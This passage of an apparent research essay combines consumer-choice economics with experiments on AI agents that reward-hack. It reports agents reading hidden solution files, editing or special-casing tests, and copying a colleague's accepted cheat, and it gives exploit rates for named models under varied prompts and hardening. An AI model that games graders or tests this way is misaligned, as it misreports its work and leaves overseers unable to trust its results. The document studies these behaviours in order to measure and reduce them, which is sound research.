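| Standard | 19 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| Largest | 24 | 6 | 11 | 7 |

The larger space contained correct repairs for more faults, but Prophet found fewer correct repairs. In some cases an incorrect repair passed the tests first, and in others Prophet ran out of time. Prophet stops at the first change that passes, so its result depends on the search order as well as the ranking.

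The model also omits willingness, but a surcharge on off-path routes can again represent reluctance. When honest work costs at least 4 and costs are independent, a surcharge of 3 reduces gaming from 54% to 25% if the optimizer finds 10 routes. If it finds 100, it still games 83% of the time. A surcharge of 5, which exceeds the minimum cost of honest work, reduces gaming to 3% with 10 routes and practically zero with 100. A penalty on every off-path route has the same effect. A penalty that seems to work against a weak optimizer may therefore fail against a stronger one, even if both face the same costs.

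## Whether observed choices can separate discovery from cost

Researchers can usually see which route an optimizer took, but not which other routes it had found or what they would have cost. Suppose an AI agent games its proxy on 30% of its tasks. It might find an exploit on 30% of tasks and use it every time, find one on half the tasks and use it on 60% of those, or find one on every task and use it 30% of the time. In each case, the discovery rate multiplied by the use rate is 0.3. Observing more tasks would make the 30% estimate more precise but would not help distinguish between these explanations.

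The explanations still predict different results if the agent reads a description of the exploit before every task. Gaming should rise to 100% in the first case, stay at 30% in the second and rise to 60% in the third. A developer who knew only the original 30% figure could not tell whether publishing the description would be harmless.

### Consideration sets

Economists have the same problem with shoppers, who may leave a product on the shelf because they dislike it or because they never noticed it. The consideration set is the group of options that a person actually weighs up, so it corresponds to the found set. In a framework that goes back to the econometrician Charles Manski in 1977, the probability of choosing option j is

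P(j) = Σ_C π(C) × P(j | C).

Here C is one possible consideration set, π(C) is the probability that the person considers exactly the options in C, and P(j | C) is the probability that the person chooses j from C. The sum runs over every possible set.

In the four-route example, A and B are on-path and cost 10 and 8, while C and D are off-path and cost 9 and 3. Suppose the set of routes the optimizer finds varies from task to task.

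| Found set | Share of tasks | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60% | B, on-path |
| A, C | 10% | C, off-path |
| A, B, C, D | 30% | D, off-path |

The optimizer games on 40% of tasks, and a quarter of that gaming happens because it overlooked B, an honest route. The example also shows why a discovery rate should refer to a particular exploit. Most of the gaming uses D, which the optimizer finds on only 30% of tasks. An overall discovery rate would hide this dependence on search, because C is in every found set and the optimizer therefore knows some off-path route on 100% of tasks.

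An optimizer that knew all four routes on every task could make the same choices if its preferences varied in the right way. Bhattacharya and Martin (2026), in *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare*, prove a general version of this for consumers whose consideration sets are stable, meaning that they don't change with prices. For any such model, they construct another in which people consider every option and still make the same choices. They do this by giving each overlooked option a value lower than that of every option the person did consider. Sales data therefore can't distinguish a product that someone never noticed from one that the person would refuse at any price.

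The twin fails if a large enough subsidy would persuade almost everyone who knew about the option to take it. The share who still don't take it must then have overlooked it. A similar test for gaming would make an exploit so rewarding that anyone who knew about it would use it. But some people might refuse however large the reward, as the die-roll experiments suggest. A huge reward would also encourage people to look for exploits, so the set of exploits each person has found would no longer stay fixed.

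A good statistical fit doesn't show whether discovery or cost explains the choices either. *Consider or Choose?* (2023) studies a model in which demand depends only on how likely customers are to have each consideration set, and choice within the set is greatly simplified. It concludes that consideration sets alone can explain why models of both consideration and choice predict well.

The distinction is unnecessary for some purposes. Low sales of a fuel-efficient car may mean that buyers don't value fuel efficiency or that they don't know about the car. Bhattacharya and Martin show that an economist can calculate how a tax on cars affects buyers' welfare without knowing which is true, provided that the set of cars each buyer considers stays stable and the economist knows how demand responds to prices and income. If higher prices make people consider fewer cars, the economist can still bound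 the effect by assuming a limit on how many buyers' sets change. But if the availability explanation is right, the set of options doesn't stay stable as an optimizer gets stronger, because a stronger optimizer finds more routes.

### Asymmetric responses to price

In *What do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021) show how to infer attention from choices and prices alone. Their simplest model has a default option, such as the insurance plan a person already holds. The person is either "asleep" and keeps the default, or awake and compares all the plans. A worse default can wake people up, but a better offer elsewhere cannot, because people who are asleep don't see it.

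If everyone compared all the plans, only price differences would matter, so raising the default's price by $100 would cause as much switching as cutting every rival's price by $100. If the price rise also prompts people to start comparing plans, it causes more switching than the cut. The following invented example has one rival plan.

| Prices | People awake | Share of them who choose the rival | Share of everyone who chooses the rival |
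|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Rival $100 cheaper | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Default $100 dearer | 60% | 50% | 30% |

Both changes create the same $100 difference, so both would lead 25% of people to choose the rival if attention stayed the same. Dividing 30% by 25% gives 1.2, which means that the price rise increased the number of people awake by a fifth. For small changes, the general result is

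∂sⱼ/∂p₀ − ∂s₀/∂pⱼ = sⱼ × ∂(log μ)/∂p₀,

where μ is the share of people awake, p₀ and pⱼ are the prices of the default and a rival, and s₀ and sⱼ are the shares of people who choose them. Researchers can estimate everything in this equation from choices except the change in μ, so they can solve for it.

This gives the change in attention but not its level. The last column of the table would be the same if the share of people awake rose from 80% to 96% and a correspondingly smaller share of them chose the rival. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl fix the level by assuming either that everyone wakes up once the default becomes bad enough or that attention follows a particular curve. The second assumption requires less variation in prices.

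They also tested the approach in an experiment where they knew which options people had seen. Each of 149 Yale students made 50 choices from random subsets of ten products at random prices. Here they used a second version of the model, in which each product has its own chance of entering the consideration set. Products were more likely to appear when their prices were higher, and the strength of this effect was 0.15. Two methods estimated it from the choices alone, at 0.137 and 0.133.

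A standard model that assumed the students saw all ten products estimated their sensitivity to price at 0.054, compared with 0.173 when the researchers took account of what each student had seen. Expensive products sold well partly because they appeared more often, so the standard model made students seem hardly to mind high prices. It also made products that rarely appeared look like products that students disliked. A researcher who assumed that an agent knew every exploit could similarly mistake a failure to find one for reluctance to use it. The experiment did not test the method's assumption about attention, because Abaluck and Adams-Prassl generated the subsets with the same kind of rule that their model assumes. Attention outside the laboratory may not follow that rule.

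Their main application was Medicare Part D, the US programme in which older people choose prescription drug insurance. More than 90% of participants keep their existing plan, and one proposal would move them automatically to less expensive plans unless they opted out. If people stay because getting used to a new plan is difficult, most will opt out. If they stay because they aren't paying attention, the change may help them. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl estimated that inattention was high. They found that moving everyone would bring negligible benefits on average, but that moving only those who would save at least $300 would bring large benefits.

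The method depends on several assumptions:

- People give a dollar the same weight whichever option they buy.
- Attention responds to prices, since constant inattention leaves no asymmetry to measure.
- The unobserved causes of attention are unrelated to those of preference.
- Some features of one product have no effect on whether people notice another.

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl accept that the plausibility of their restrictions has to be judged case by case. Bhattacharya and Martin give an example in which the first assumption fails. Everyone considers every product, but each person values leftover money 1 + λ times as much if they buy product 1 as if they buy product 2. Suppose 20% of people buy product 1, 30% buy product 2 and λ is 0.5. A small rise in the price of product 2 then increases demand for product 1 at a rate of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 per unit of price, while the same rise in the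 price of product 1 increases demand for product 2 at a rate of 1.5 × 0.06 = 0.09. The difference between these rates looks like a change in attention, even though everyone considers every product.

Researchers could apply the method to gaming by treating honest work as the default and an exploit as the rival. They would compare the effect of making honest work harder with the effect of making the exploit easier by the same amount. If the first change increased gaming more, the optimizer might have started looking for alternatives. But it might also give more weight to an extra hour of honest work than to an extra hour of gaming.

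### Dividing a rise between discovery and use

Even direct measurements of both rates would leave a problem. Suppose a weaker agent finds an exploit on 40% of tasks and uses it on half of those, so it games on 20% of tasks. A stronger agent finds an exploit on 80% of tasks and uses it on three-quarters of those, so it games on 60%, an increase of 40 percentage points.

If only discovery had changed, the rate would have risen by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If only use had changed, it would have risen by 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1. The remaining 0.1 is the product of the two increases, 0.4 and 0.25, and arises only because both changed. Whether it counts towards discovery or use depends on which change is calculated first.

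| Order | Credited to discovery | Credited to use |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery changes first | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Use changes first | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Average of the two | 0.25 | 0.15 |

Discovery therefore explains half, five-eighths or three-quarters of the rise, depending on how the joint part is assigned. Averaging treats the two rates alike, but the data do not show that it is correct. A report is more informative if it gives the joint part separately or states what would happen if one rate returned to its old value. Returning discovery to 0.4 would reduce gaming from 0.6 to 0.3, and returning use to 0.5 would reduce it to 0.4. These reductions, 0.3 and 0.2, add up to more than the whole rise.

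A more serious difficulty is that discovery and use may share a cause. Suppose both agents find the same ordinary exploit on 40% of tasks and use it half the time. The stronger agent also finds a much lower-cost exploit on another 40% of tasks and always uses it. It games on 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.6 of its tasks, and its use rate is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. These figures match the example, but no route's cost has changed and the agent is no more willing to game. Better search caused the entire rise, but the averaged calculation attributes only five-eighths of it to discovery.

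Cost could also have caused the entire rise. Suppose people give the stronger agent harder tasks, on which honest work takes more effort. The exploits it knows become more attractive, which raises the use rate to 0.75. The agent also has more reason to look for exploits, which raises the discovery rate to 0.8. Making honest work easier again would undo both changes, even though the higher discovery rate looks like an effect of stronger search.

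The use rate is also ambiguous because it depends on both cost and willingness. Suppose honest work costs 8, an exploit costs 3, and reluctance adds a penalty to the exploit's cost. If the penalty is spread evenly between 0 and 10 across tasks, the agent uses the exploit whenever the penalty is below 5, which is half the time. Raising the cost of honest work to 10.5 raises that threshold to 7.5 and the use rate to 75%. But the use rate also rises to 75% if the costs stay the same and training reduces the largest penalty from 10 to about 6.7.

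### Local knowledge of a tax credit

Research on taxpayers shows how a study can vary one factor while holding another roughly constant. The Earned Income Tax Credit gives money to low-income workers in the United States, mainly parents, and initially rises with their earnings. In 2009 a parent of two received 40 cents for each dollar earned, up to $5,028 at earnings of $12,570. A self-employed parent of two who had earned $8,000 was entitled to $3,200. By inventing another $4,570 of income, the parent could collect $1,828 more, minus the extra self-employment tax. The credit is supposed to reward work, so reported earnings are the proxy for work, and inventing them is an off-path route.

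Chetty, Friedman and Saez (2013), in *Using Differences in Knowledge across Neighborhoods*, estimated how well people in each area understood the US Earned Income Tax Credit. They measured the share of claimants who had self-employment income and reported total earnings at almost exactly the level where the credit first reaches its maximum. The share was about 6.5% in Chicago and 0.6% in Rapid City, South Dakota. The credit's main schedule is federal, so the reward for misreporting was similar in both cities.

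The gap could still reflect local enforcement, local attitudes or the kinds of business people run. Chetty and colleagues therefore examined people who moved house. Those who moved to areas with more of this misreporting became more likely to report incomes that gave them large refunds, but those who moved to areas with less of it largely kept the refunds they had been getting. People remember how the credit works after they move, whereas any effect of local enforcement should end. This asymmetry supports discovery over local costs. It is weaker evidence against willingness to misreport as an explanation, because people may also learn from their neighbours that misreporting is acceptable and keep that attitude when they move.

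Chetty and colleagues then looked at wages, which are much harder to misreport because employers report them too. A first child makes a parent eligible for a much larger credit, so the researchers compared how parents' wages changed after a first birth in areas where people knew more or less about the credit. In high-knowledge areas, wages moved towards levels that brought larger refunds, mostly because low earners earned more. In the range where the credit grows with earnings, their estimates imply that a 10% increase in what a worker keeps from an extra dollar raises earnings by about 3%. Knowledge of the credit encouraged real work as well as false reports, so people can also discover the reward for an on-path route.

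### Whether Danish taxpayers are unwilling or unable to cheat

Nearly every taxpayer knows they could declare less than they earn, so discovery should matter little for simple tax evasion. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied such evasion in an experiment with more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and deliberately left the rest unaudited. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people from both groups.

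The audits found that Danish taxpayers had failed to declare about 42% of the income that no one else reported, but only about 0.3% of the income that an employer, a bank or another third party reported. Third parties reported around 95% of all income, so taxpayers evaded tax on about 2% of the total. If Danes paid their taxes mainly because they were unwilling to cheat, they should have declared more of the income that no one else reported. These results suggest that most are unable to cheat rather than unwilling, although people more willing to evade tax may also be more likely to choose self-employment.

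The audit letters increased the expected penalty without teaching anyone a new way to evade tax. Recipients declared more self-reported income, and a letter announcing a certain audit had a larger effect than one giving a 50% chance. The letters had no effect on income reported by third parties, where there was almost no evasion to deter. People audited the year before also declared more self-reported income, but a past audit is a less clear test of cost because taxpayers can learn from it what auditors overlook as well as what they catch.

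Kleven and colleagues also used jumps in the tax schedule to see whether people evade more when each undeclared krone saves them more tax. Higher marginal tax rates increased evasion of self-reported income, but this effect was small compared with their effect on legal tax avoidance. The reward for evasion therefore seems to have mattered less than who reported the income.

Third-party reporting may either remove a route or raise its expected penalty. Suppose an employee could save 1,000 kroner in tax by leaving out some wages but, if caught, would owe the tax plus a fine of 1,000 kroner. The employee would gain 900 kroner on average if the chance of detection were 5%, but lose 900 if it were 95%. Kleven and colleagues explain their results this way, extending the standard model of rational tax evasion to distinguish between income that third parties report and income that they don't. On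 this account, third-party reporting changes the cost of the route, not its availability.

But if the authority compares every return with employers' figures and corrects any difference, leaving out wages never lowers the tax bill. The route no longer exists, because a taxpayer would gain nothing even without a fine. Abolishing the fine would therefore help to distinguish the two explanations. A false return with a 95% chance of detection would then still be worth 50 kroner on average, so some people might try it, whereas evasion should stay near zero if correction were certain. The Danish experiment only increased the threat of audits, so it could not separate the explanations. Near-perfect matching probably makes the route both less available and more costly, because it cancels most of the gain and makes a fine almost certain.

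### Tests that would separate the factors

The most direct test is to tell everyone about the exploit, so that the gaming rate equals the use rate. If gaming rises from 30% to 100%, only lack of discovery had limited it. If it stays at 30%, everyone willing to use the exploit had probably already found it.

A rise to 60% is harder to interpret. If people who find the exploit unaided are no more willing to use it than anyone else, then 50% had found it before disclosure, and 60% of those who knew about it used it. But people who want to cheat may be the ones who look for exploits. In that case, perhaps only 30% had found it and all of them used it, while 43% of the others used it once they were told. Disclosure can also change people's willingness to use the exploit or the penalty they expect, since they may take the description as permission or as a sign that someone is watching.

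Researchers can distinguish some of these possibilities by measuring discovery directly. They can ask people which routes they know about, or search records for evidence that someone found an exploit and didn't use it. But people who have cheated may deny knowing how, and the question itself may reveal the exploit. If only people who use an exploit leave evidence of having found it, everyone who found it will appear to have used it. Chetty and colleagues had a related problem. They measured knowledge through misreporting, so they could not count people who understood how to maximize the credit but reported their income honestly.

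Another test is to change the exploit's cost without making it easier or harder to notice, as the Danish letters did for tax evasion. Changing the cost of honest work is less informative by itself, because it may lead people to search for an exploit. Combining that change with disclosure would reveal this effect. Suppose researchers randomly assign people to four groups and observe these gaming rates.

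| | Easy honest work | Hard honest work |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit not disclosed | 20% | 45% |
| Exploit disclosed | 50% | 75% |

The bottom row gives use rates of 0.5 and 0.75. Dividing the top row by the bottom row gives discovery rates of 0.4 and 0.6. Harder work therefore increased discovery as well as use. If discovery had stayed at 0.4, gaming without disclosure would have risen only to 30%. The calculation assumes that people who find the exploit unaided use it as often as people whom the researchers tell about it, so measuring discovery directly would still be a useful check.

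To separate cost from willingness, researchers must make another change, to norms or training, while everyone knows the exploit and all costs stay fixed. A reminder that the exploit breaks the rules would work only if it didn't also make people expect closer inspection. These experiments are easier to run on AI models than on taxpayers, since researchers can give copies of the same model identical tasks with and without a description of the exploit.

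## Experiments that change discovery or cost

Several teams ran experiments of this kind on AI agents in 2025 and 2026, but none used the full four-group design. Most deliberately changed one thing, such as the difficulty of a task or the location of an exploit, but other things often changed with it.

### Harder honest work

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* gives agents computing jobs such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up a program. An agent can do every job honestly, but it can also skip steps, make up intermediate results or use information it finds near the task files. Each step has a standard and a hard version. The hard versions have more data, tighter limits on time and memory, and more checks, but the exploits stay the same. Agents that finished honestly needed a median of 12 tool calls (separate commands) for the standard versions and 23 for the hard ones.

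Exploit rates rose in all 13 models. The table shows five of them.

| Model | Standard version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

If difficulty had no effect and each model's rate were equally likely to rise or fall, all 13 would rise only once in 8,192 tries. The evidence about any single model is much weaker, because each run cost $5 to $50 and so each model attempted only 10 instances of each of the four kinds of job, plus 35 chains of linked steps. For example, the rise for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is not statistically significant.

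The cost claim predicts this pattern, because an exploit that takes the same effort saves more when honest work takes twice as long. But the hard versions probably changed discovery too. An agent that issues 23 commands has more chances to come across an exploit than one that issues 12. The hard versions also add decoy files, which the benchmark elsewhere groups with cached answers as material that agents might misuse. The monitoring software counts opening certain files as an exploit, so an agent that explores more widely can have a higher exploit rate without being more willing to cheat.

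The chain results point more specifically to the risk of failure. Exploit rates rose sharply when a chain reached five steps and then levelled off. In every kind of job, the fifth step is the first that the agent can't check for itself, because the grader uses hidden data or its own measurements. Longer chains also give an agent more chances to cheat, but that alone would produce a steadier rise.

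In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth and colleagues varied difficulty more cleanly. Their agents played puzzles on a simulated computer that contained a bug in the game's code and a file with the solution. The researchers cut the number of guesses in the word game Wordle from six to two, raised the number of disks in Tower of Hanoi from three to seven, and shuffled a sliding puzzle with 50 random moves instead of 5. The exploits stayed in the same places, and searching files did not use up turns. For most of the five models, in most of the games, the exploit rate rose steadily with difficulty.

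Even here, difficulty may have affected whether the model found the bug. In one published record of a two-guess game, the model read the game's source code before guessing and found the bug there. A player with six guesses has less reason to read the code first.

Experimenters can limit the role of search by showing an agent an exploit and then letting its honest attempt fail. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) gave agents examples of a colleague's code that tricked the grading program. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used the trick in fewer than 1% of its first attempts. When a first attempt failed, the agent saw the error report and could try again. It then used the trick in 14.5% of these cases with three examples and 24.9% with ten.

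The agent could see the trick from the start, so discovery explains less of this rise than it could in the other experiments. But the problems where the first attempt failed were harder on average, and each retry gave the agent another chance to cheat. The error report may also have helped the agent see what the trick was for.

### Hardening the environment

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* also tested four changes to the environment that make exploits harder to use. Together they cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. Agents still completed 82.8% of tasks, compared with 83.2% before, so honest work had not become noticeably harder.

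| Change to the environment | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Fewer files within the agent's reach | 4.1% |
| Random file names or markers | 5.2% |
| Stricter grading that agents can't alter | 3.8% |
| Verification of each step | 4.4% |
| All four | 0.8% |

Experiments can change both the availability and the cost of a route. Removing a file of answers closes a route. In one log-searching task, an agent that had copied answers from such a file solved the task honestly once the file was gone. Random names may leave a route open but make it harder to find or use. Verifying results closes the route for an agent that can't produce a convincing forgery and raises the cost for one that can.

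Testing each change alone doesn't show how much it contributes to the combined effect either. Individually, the four changes lower the exploit rate by 2.4, 1.3, 2.7 and 2.1 percentage points. These reductions add up to 8.5 points, more than the 5.7-point reduction from using all four together, because some of the changes stop the same exploits.

### Tasks with no honest route

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, removed the honest route to passing. They changed the tests for programming problems to contradict the written specification, which made correct code fail. They told agents to follow the specification when the two conflicted, so any agent that passed had cheated.

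In the four-route example, the honest route to a passing score now has an infinite cost. An optimizer that chose routes only by cost would cheat whenever it knew how. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks in a set based on large software projects but on only 2.9% in a set of short programming problems. Because some ways to cheat are obvious, such as editing a test or writing code that recognizes it, an agent that could see the tests and still did not cheat was most likely unwilling to.

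The instructions strongly affected agents' willingness to cheat. On short problems with contradictory tests, the loosest prompt told agents to pass all the tests, while the strictest told them to stop and explain if a test was flawed. Both prompts forbade changing the tests. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of tasks with the loosest prompt and 1% with the strictest. For o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. The exploits and tests were the same under both prompts, but the strictest prompt also gave agents an acceptable alternative to passing.

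Another experiment let agents ask for human help, which ended the task immediately, instead of continuing to submit failing code. On large software tasks with contradictory tests, this lowered the cheating rate from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. The option made honesty easier, but it also signaled to agents that giving up was acceptable, so the experiment can't separate the effect of cost from that of willingness.

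On the impossible tasks, agents cheated more when the original version was easier, which is the reverse of the pattern in the other benchmarks. The results need not contradict each other, because no honest solution could pass an impossible task, however easy the original was. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent may need time to understand a complicated project even if it only wants to cheat. If so, the original task's difficulty partly measures how much effort the exploit takes, and agents cheat less as that effort rises. However, the researchers did not assign difficulty at random, so easy and hard projects may differ in other ways.

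Changing agents' access to the tests came closer to isolating the effect of route availability. When agents could read the tests but not edit them, Claude Opus 4.1 cheated much less, because it had mainly cheated by editing them. Read-only access did not block other ways of tricking the tests. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, but it also made agents worse at the original, solvable tasks.

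### How much effort exploits take

None of these experiments directly measures whether exploits take less effort than honest work, but individual cases suggest that they can. In the log-searching task, the honest solution takes about eight tool calls, while the agent that copied the answers needed two. Another agent wrote that checking a folder of metadata would be "much more efficient than scanning hundreds of megabytes of raw logs".

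In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) measured effort more systematically and used it to detect exploits. They trained models on mathematics and programming problems with planted loopholes. In one version, the question to a mathematics problem contained the correct answer, disguised as an identification number. A model could copy this number and still write several paragraphs of plausible reasoning.

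The researchers cut the model's reasoning short at different points, made it answer immediately and recorded how often it earned the reward. Suppose an honest model succeeds 10% of the time with no reasoning and improves steadily to 90% with its full reasoning. Its average across the cut-offs is 50%. A model that copies the answer might succeed 90% of the time wherever the reasoning stops, so its average is 90%. A high average means the model needed little of its written reasoning to get the reward.

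Wang and colleagues flagged a response as an exploit if its average was higher than the model's typical value before training. In one mathematics test, this method reached an F1 score close to 1, where 1 means no missed exploits and no false alarms. A much larger model that read the same reasoning for signs of cheating levelled off at around 0.7.

The models therefore needed less reasoning to exploit these loopholes than to solve the problems, but they did not write less. The length of their reasoning changed during training much as it did for honest models, presumably because the reward depended only on the final answer. The advantage of the exploit was reliability, since a leaked answer is correct however hard the problem is. The relevant part of route cost in this setting was the risk of failure, as it was in the loophole experiments of Lyu and colleagues.

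In a smaller experiment, Wang and colleagues changed how much work the exploit required. They replaced the leaked answer with a calculation of one to three steps that produced it, such as 3 × 3 + 3 for 12. The model, the problems and the reward for a correct answer stayed the same. More steps slowed learning considerably, but in every version the model eventually earned nearly the maximum reward.

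The slower learning fits the cost claim, but discovery could also explain it. A model is less likely to use a disguised answer correctly in its early attempts, and training can reinforce only attempts that succeed. The similar final rewards suggest that even a three-step calculation was easier than solving the problem. A stronger test would lengthen the calculation until solving the problem became easier. The cost claim predicts that the model would then stop using the exploit.

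The study also can't establish that exploits usually take less effort than honest work. The researchers chose loopholes that were easy to use, and a detector that looks for low effort would miss an exploit that takes more.

### Hiding an exploit

Roth and colleagues varied how hard it was for the agent to discover the Wordle solution file, using six levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, the instructions told the agent where the file was. At the next, the agent had to list the contents of its home folder, where the file was stored among others. At further levels, the file was deeper in the system and there were more decoys. At the hardest level, the file was also encrypted, with the key stored elsewhere.

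The exploit rate fell as the file became harder to find. Two models, Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5, read the file in every run when the instructions gave its location, but never read it at the levels where it was harder to find. Each model had 30 runs per level.

The higher levels changed cost as well as discovery, because opening a deeply buried file takes more commands and decrypting it takes more still. The two easiest levels differ much less in cost, since listing a folder takes one command and doesn't use a turn. That extra effort can hardly explain a fall from 100% to zero.

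The researchers counted only reads of the file, so a model that never looked and a model that saw the file's name but left it alone would both count as not having used the exploit. The simplest explanation for the two models is that they never looked. The instructions may also have implied permission, since an agent that learns of a file from them could reasonably treat it as material for the task, especially as nothing in the prompt forbade opening it.

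In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) later measured how much such signals matter. They placed a folder with the solution and the grading tests in the workspace of each of 89 realistic computing tasks. They gave the agent either no added instruction or one of four that told it not to use the exploit, each revealing more about the exploit than the last. The table gives the exploit rates of three of the five models.

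| Added instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 30.7% | 47.7% |
| Avoid unintended ways of solving the task | 15.9% | 17.4% | 59.8% |
| Do not exploit a possible information leak | 5.7% | 2.3% | 52.3% |
| Do not open files with solutions or tests | 0.0% | 1.1% | 7.0% |
| Do not read the folder (named) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 stopped using the exploit entirely under the last instruction, which tells every agent where to look. If agents used every exploit they knew about, that instruction's row would have the highest rates. Gemini 3.1 Pro was much less responsive, and its rate was higher with a general warning than with none, though that difference could be due to chance.

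An agent told where an exploit is can therefore use it every time or never, depending on what else the instructions imply. The Wordle and terminal experiments used different tasks and mostly different models, so comparing them does not show how much of the 100% in Wordle came from permission. The comparison does show that the 100% is a poor estimate of how often the same models would use a file they had found themselves. A better test would mention the file as an accidental leak without inviting or forbidding its use.

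Roth and colleagues also let agents play ten games of Wordle in a row and remember the earlier ones. Three models used the solution file. They often played several games before first using it, and afterwards they almost always used it again. We would expect this pattern if discovery had been the main obstacle.

However, the high reuse rate covers only agents that had already shown they were willing to use the exploit by using it once. It therefore does not measure how often agents use an exploit they find. Reuse also took less effort than first use, because the agent no longer had to search for the file.

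### Knowledge before training

The experiments on hidden files concern where an exploit is located. Other experiments teach a model how exploits work before reinforcement learning begins. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025, and Hu and colleagues adapted their design for four smaller models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

These models were trained to solve hard programming problems, with rewards based on a grading program that had three known weaknesses. Before this training, the models read synthetic documents that described the testing environment, including the weaknesses. The instructions during training did not mention the weaknesses. All four models learned to exploit the grading program, although one did so later and less often than the others.

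In separate runs, the instructions described the weaknesses, in wording that ranged from asking for exploits to forbidding them. The models again learned to exploit them. Prohibitions delayed and reduced the behaviour but did not prevent it. A stricter grader, used only for checking, accepted almost none of the solutions in these runs. Honest work was earning very little, so an exploit could be the better option without being especially easy.

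Hu and colleagues prepared some models with only the documents and others with only the training to find out which mattered. They then gave code from each model to new agents as an example. Code from models with both the documents and the training led several of these agents to adopt exploits, but almost none did so when the code came from models with only one of the two.

This supports the view that the effects of discovery and payoff multiply. Exploits that the documents had made available to the model became common because of the rewards. The comparison is indirect, though, because it measures how often other agents copied exploits, not how often the models used them. The documents may also have made the model more willing to use exploits, since a model that reads about them as ordinary facts of its environment may treat them as normal.

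An agent shown a working exploit may still be unable to use it. Most of the openly available models almost never copied the exploits in the examples. Hu and colleagues point out that such a model may be unwilling to copy an exploit, or unable to recognize or reproduce it. The gaming rate after disclosure therefore measures willingness only if agents can carry out the exploits they have seen.

### A colleague's shortcut

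In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied what happens when agents can see one another's work. The agents worked on problems from *ImpossibleBench*, with instructions that forbade cheating and told them to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. In the main team experiment, teams of 4 or 16 agents could read the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. Code that passed the tests was labelled as accepted, even if it had passed by cheating.

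Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The agents' own earlier behaviour determined who saw a cheat, so this comparison is not a clean experiment. If a problem makes cheating easy or tempting, successive agents are more likely to cheat on it, even if they never see each other's code.

In other experiments, Vaid controlled what the record contained. GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the study, cheated 44% of the time without an accepted cheat in the record and 96% of the time with one. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 9% to 86%, while GPT-5.6 Terra went from 17% to 58%. Seeing the cheat therefore had a large effect even without the differences between problems.

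An agent that sees an accepted cheat learns how to pass. It also learns that cheating works, that the system doesn't punish it, and that a colleague was willing to do it. The code reveals the route, while the word "accepted" may lower the penalty and the risk of failure that the agent expects. Several of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Luna help to separate these effects. The table shows how often agents cheated with and without a cheat in view, and with and without a sentence saying that code that passed the visible tests would count as accepted.

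| | No acceptance sentence | Acceptance sentence |
|---|---|---|
| No cheat in view | 4 of 68 (6%) | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| Cheat in view | 54 of 84 (64%) | 81 of 84 (96%) |

In the bottom-right cell, the cheat was also labeled "accepted". The four results do not come from a single randomized experiment, and the two rows used different numbers of problems, so small differences mean little. The large differences suggest that both the cheat and the sentence mattered. The sentence greatly increased cheating even though it described no way to cheat.

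Dividing the gaming rate without disclosure by the rate with it measures discovery only if agents are equally willing to cheat in both conditions, and these figures suggest that they were not. The calculation gives a discovery rate of 9% without the sentence and 46% with it, a fivefold difference. But the agents could see the tests from the start, so many probably could have thought of a way to cheat with or without the sentence. The sentence more plausibly made them readier to look for a cheat or to use one, which the calculation counts as discovery.

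Other experiments left the cheat visible but changed how the record described it. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the colleague reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated. Agents evidently respond to the prospect of a penalty, but learning of a method can lead them to cheat even after a reviewer has rejected it.

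Vaid also tested adding a note that the visible test was faulty. Copying fell from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1 and from 95% to 81% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The note did not change the cheat or the conditions for acceptance, so neither discovery nor effort explains the fall. The note probably changed what agents thought they were supposed to do.

Another experiment changed what agents believed about honest work. When the record showed that six honest colleagues' code had failed, 14% of agents cheated, compared with none when the record was empty. No one had shown these agents a way to cheat. The failures suggested that honest code would not pass, which raised the apparent cost of working honestly, but they may also have prompted agents to look for alternatives.

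Claude Opus 5.5 had an example of a successful cheat and a sign that the system would accept it, and it had no honest way to pass. It never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid considers it unlikely that the model was unable to cheat, which leaves unwillingness as the explanation.

### From an effect to a trend

Changing the record in Vaid's study comes closest to holding discovery and effort fixed, because every agent saw the same cheat on the same kind of task. These changes isolate the effect of approval, which may combine a lower expected penalty with a change in norms. Read-only tests isolate availability fairly well because they remove a route that agents already know. The longer calculations in Wang and colleagues' study give the best control over an exploit's effort, but they also make the exploit harder to discover during training. The first two levels of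 the Wordle experiment isolate discovery only if agents didn't take disclosure as permission. Harder tasks do not separate the effort of honest work from discovery.

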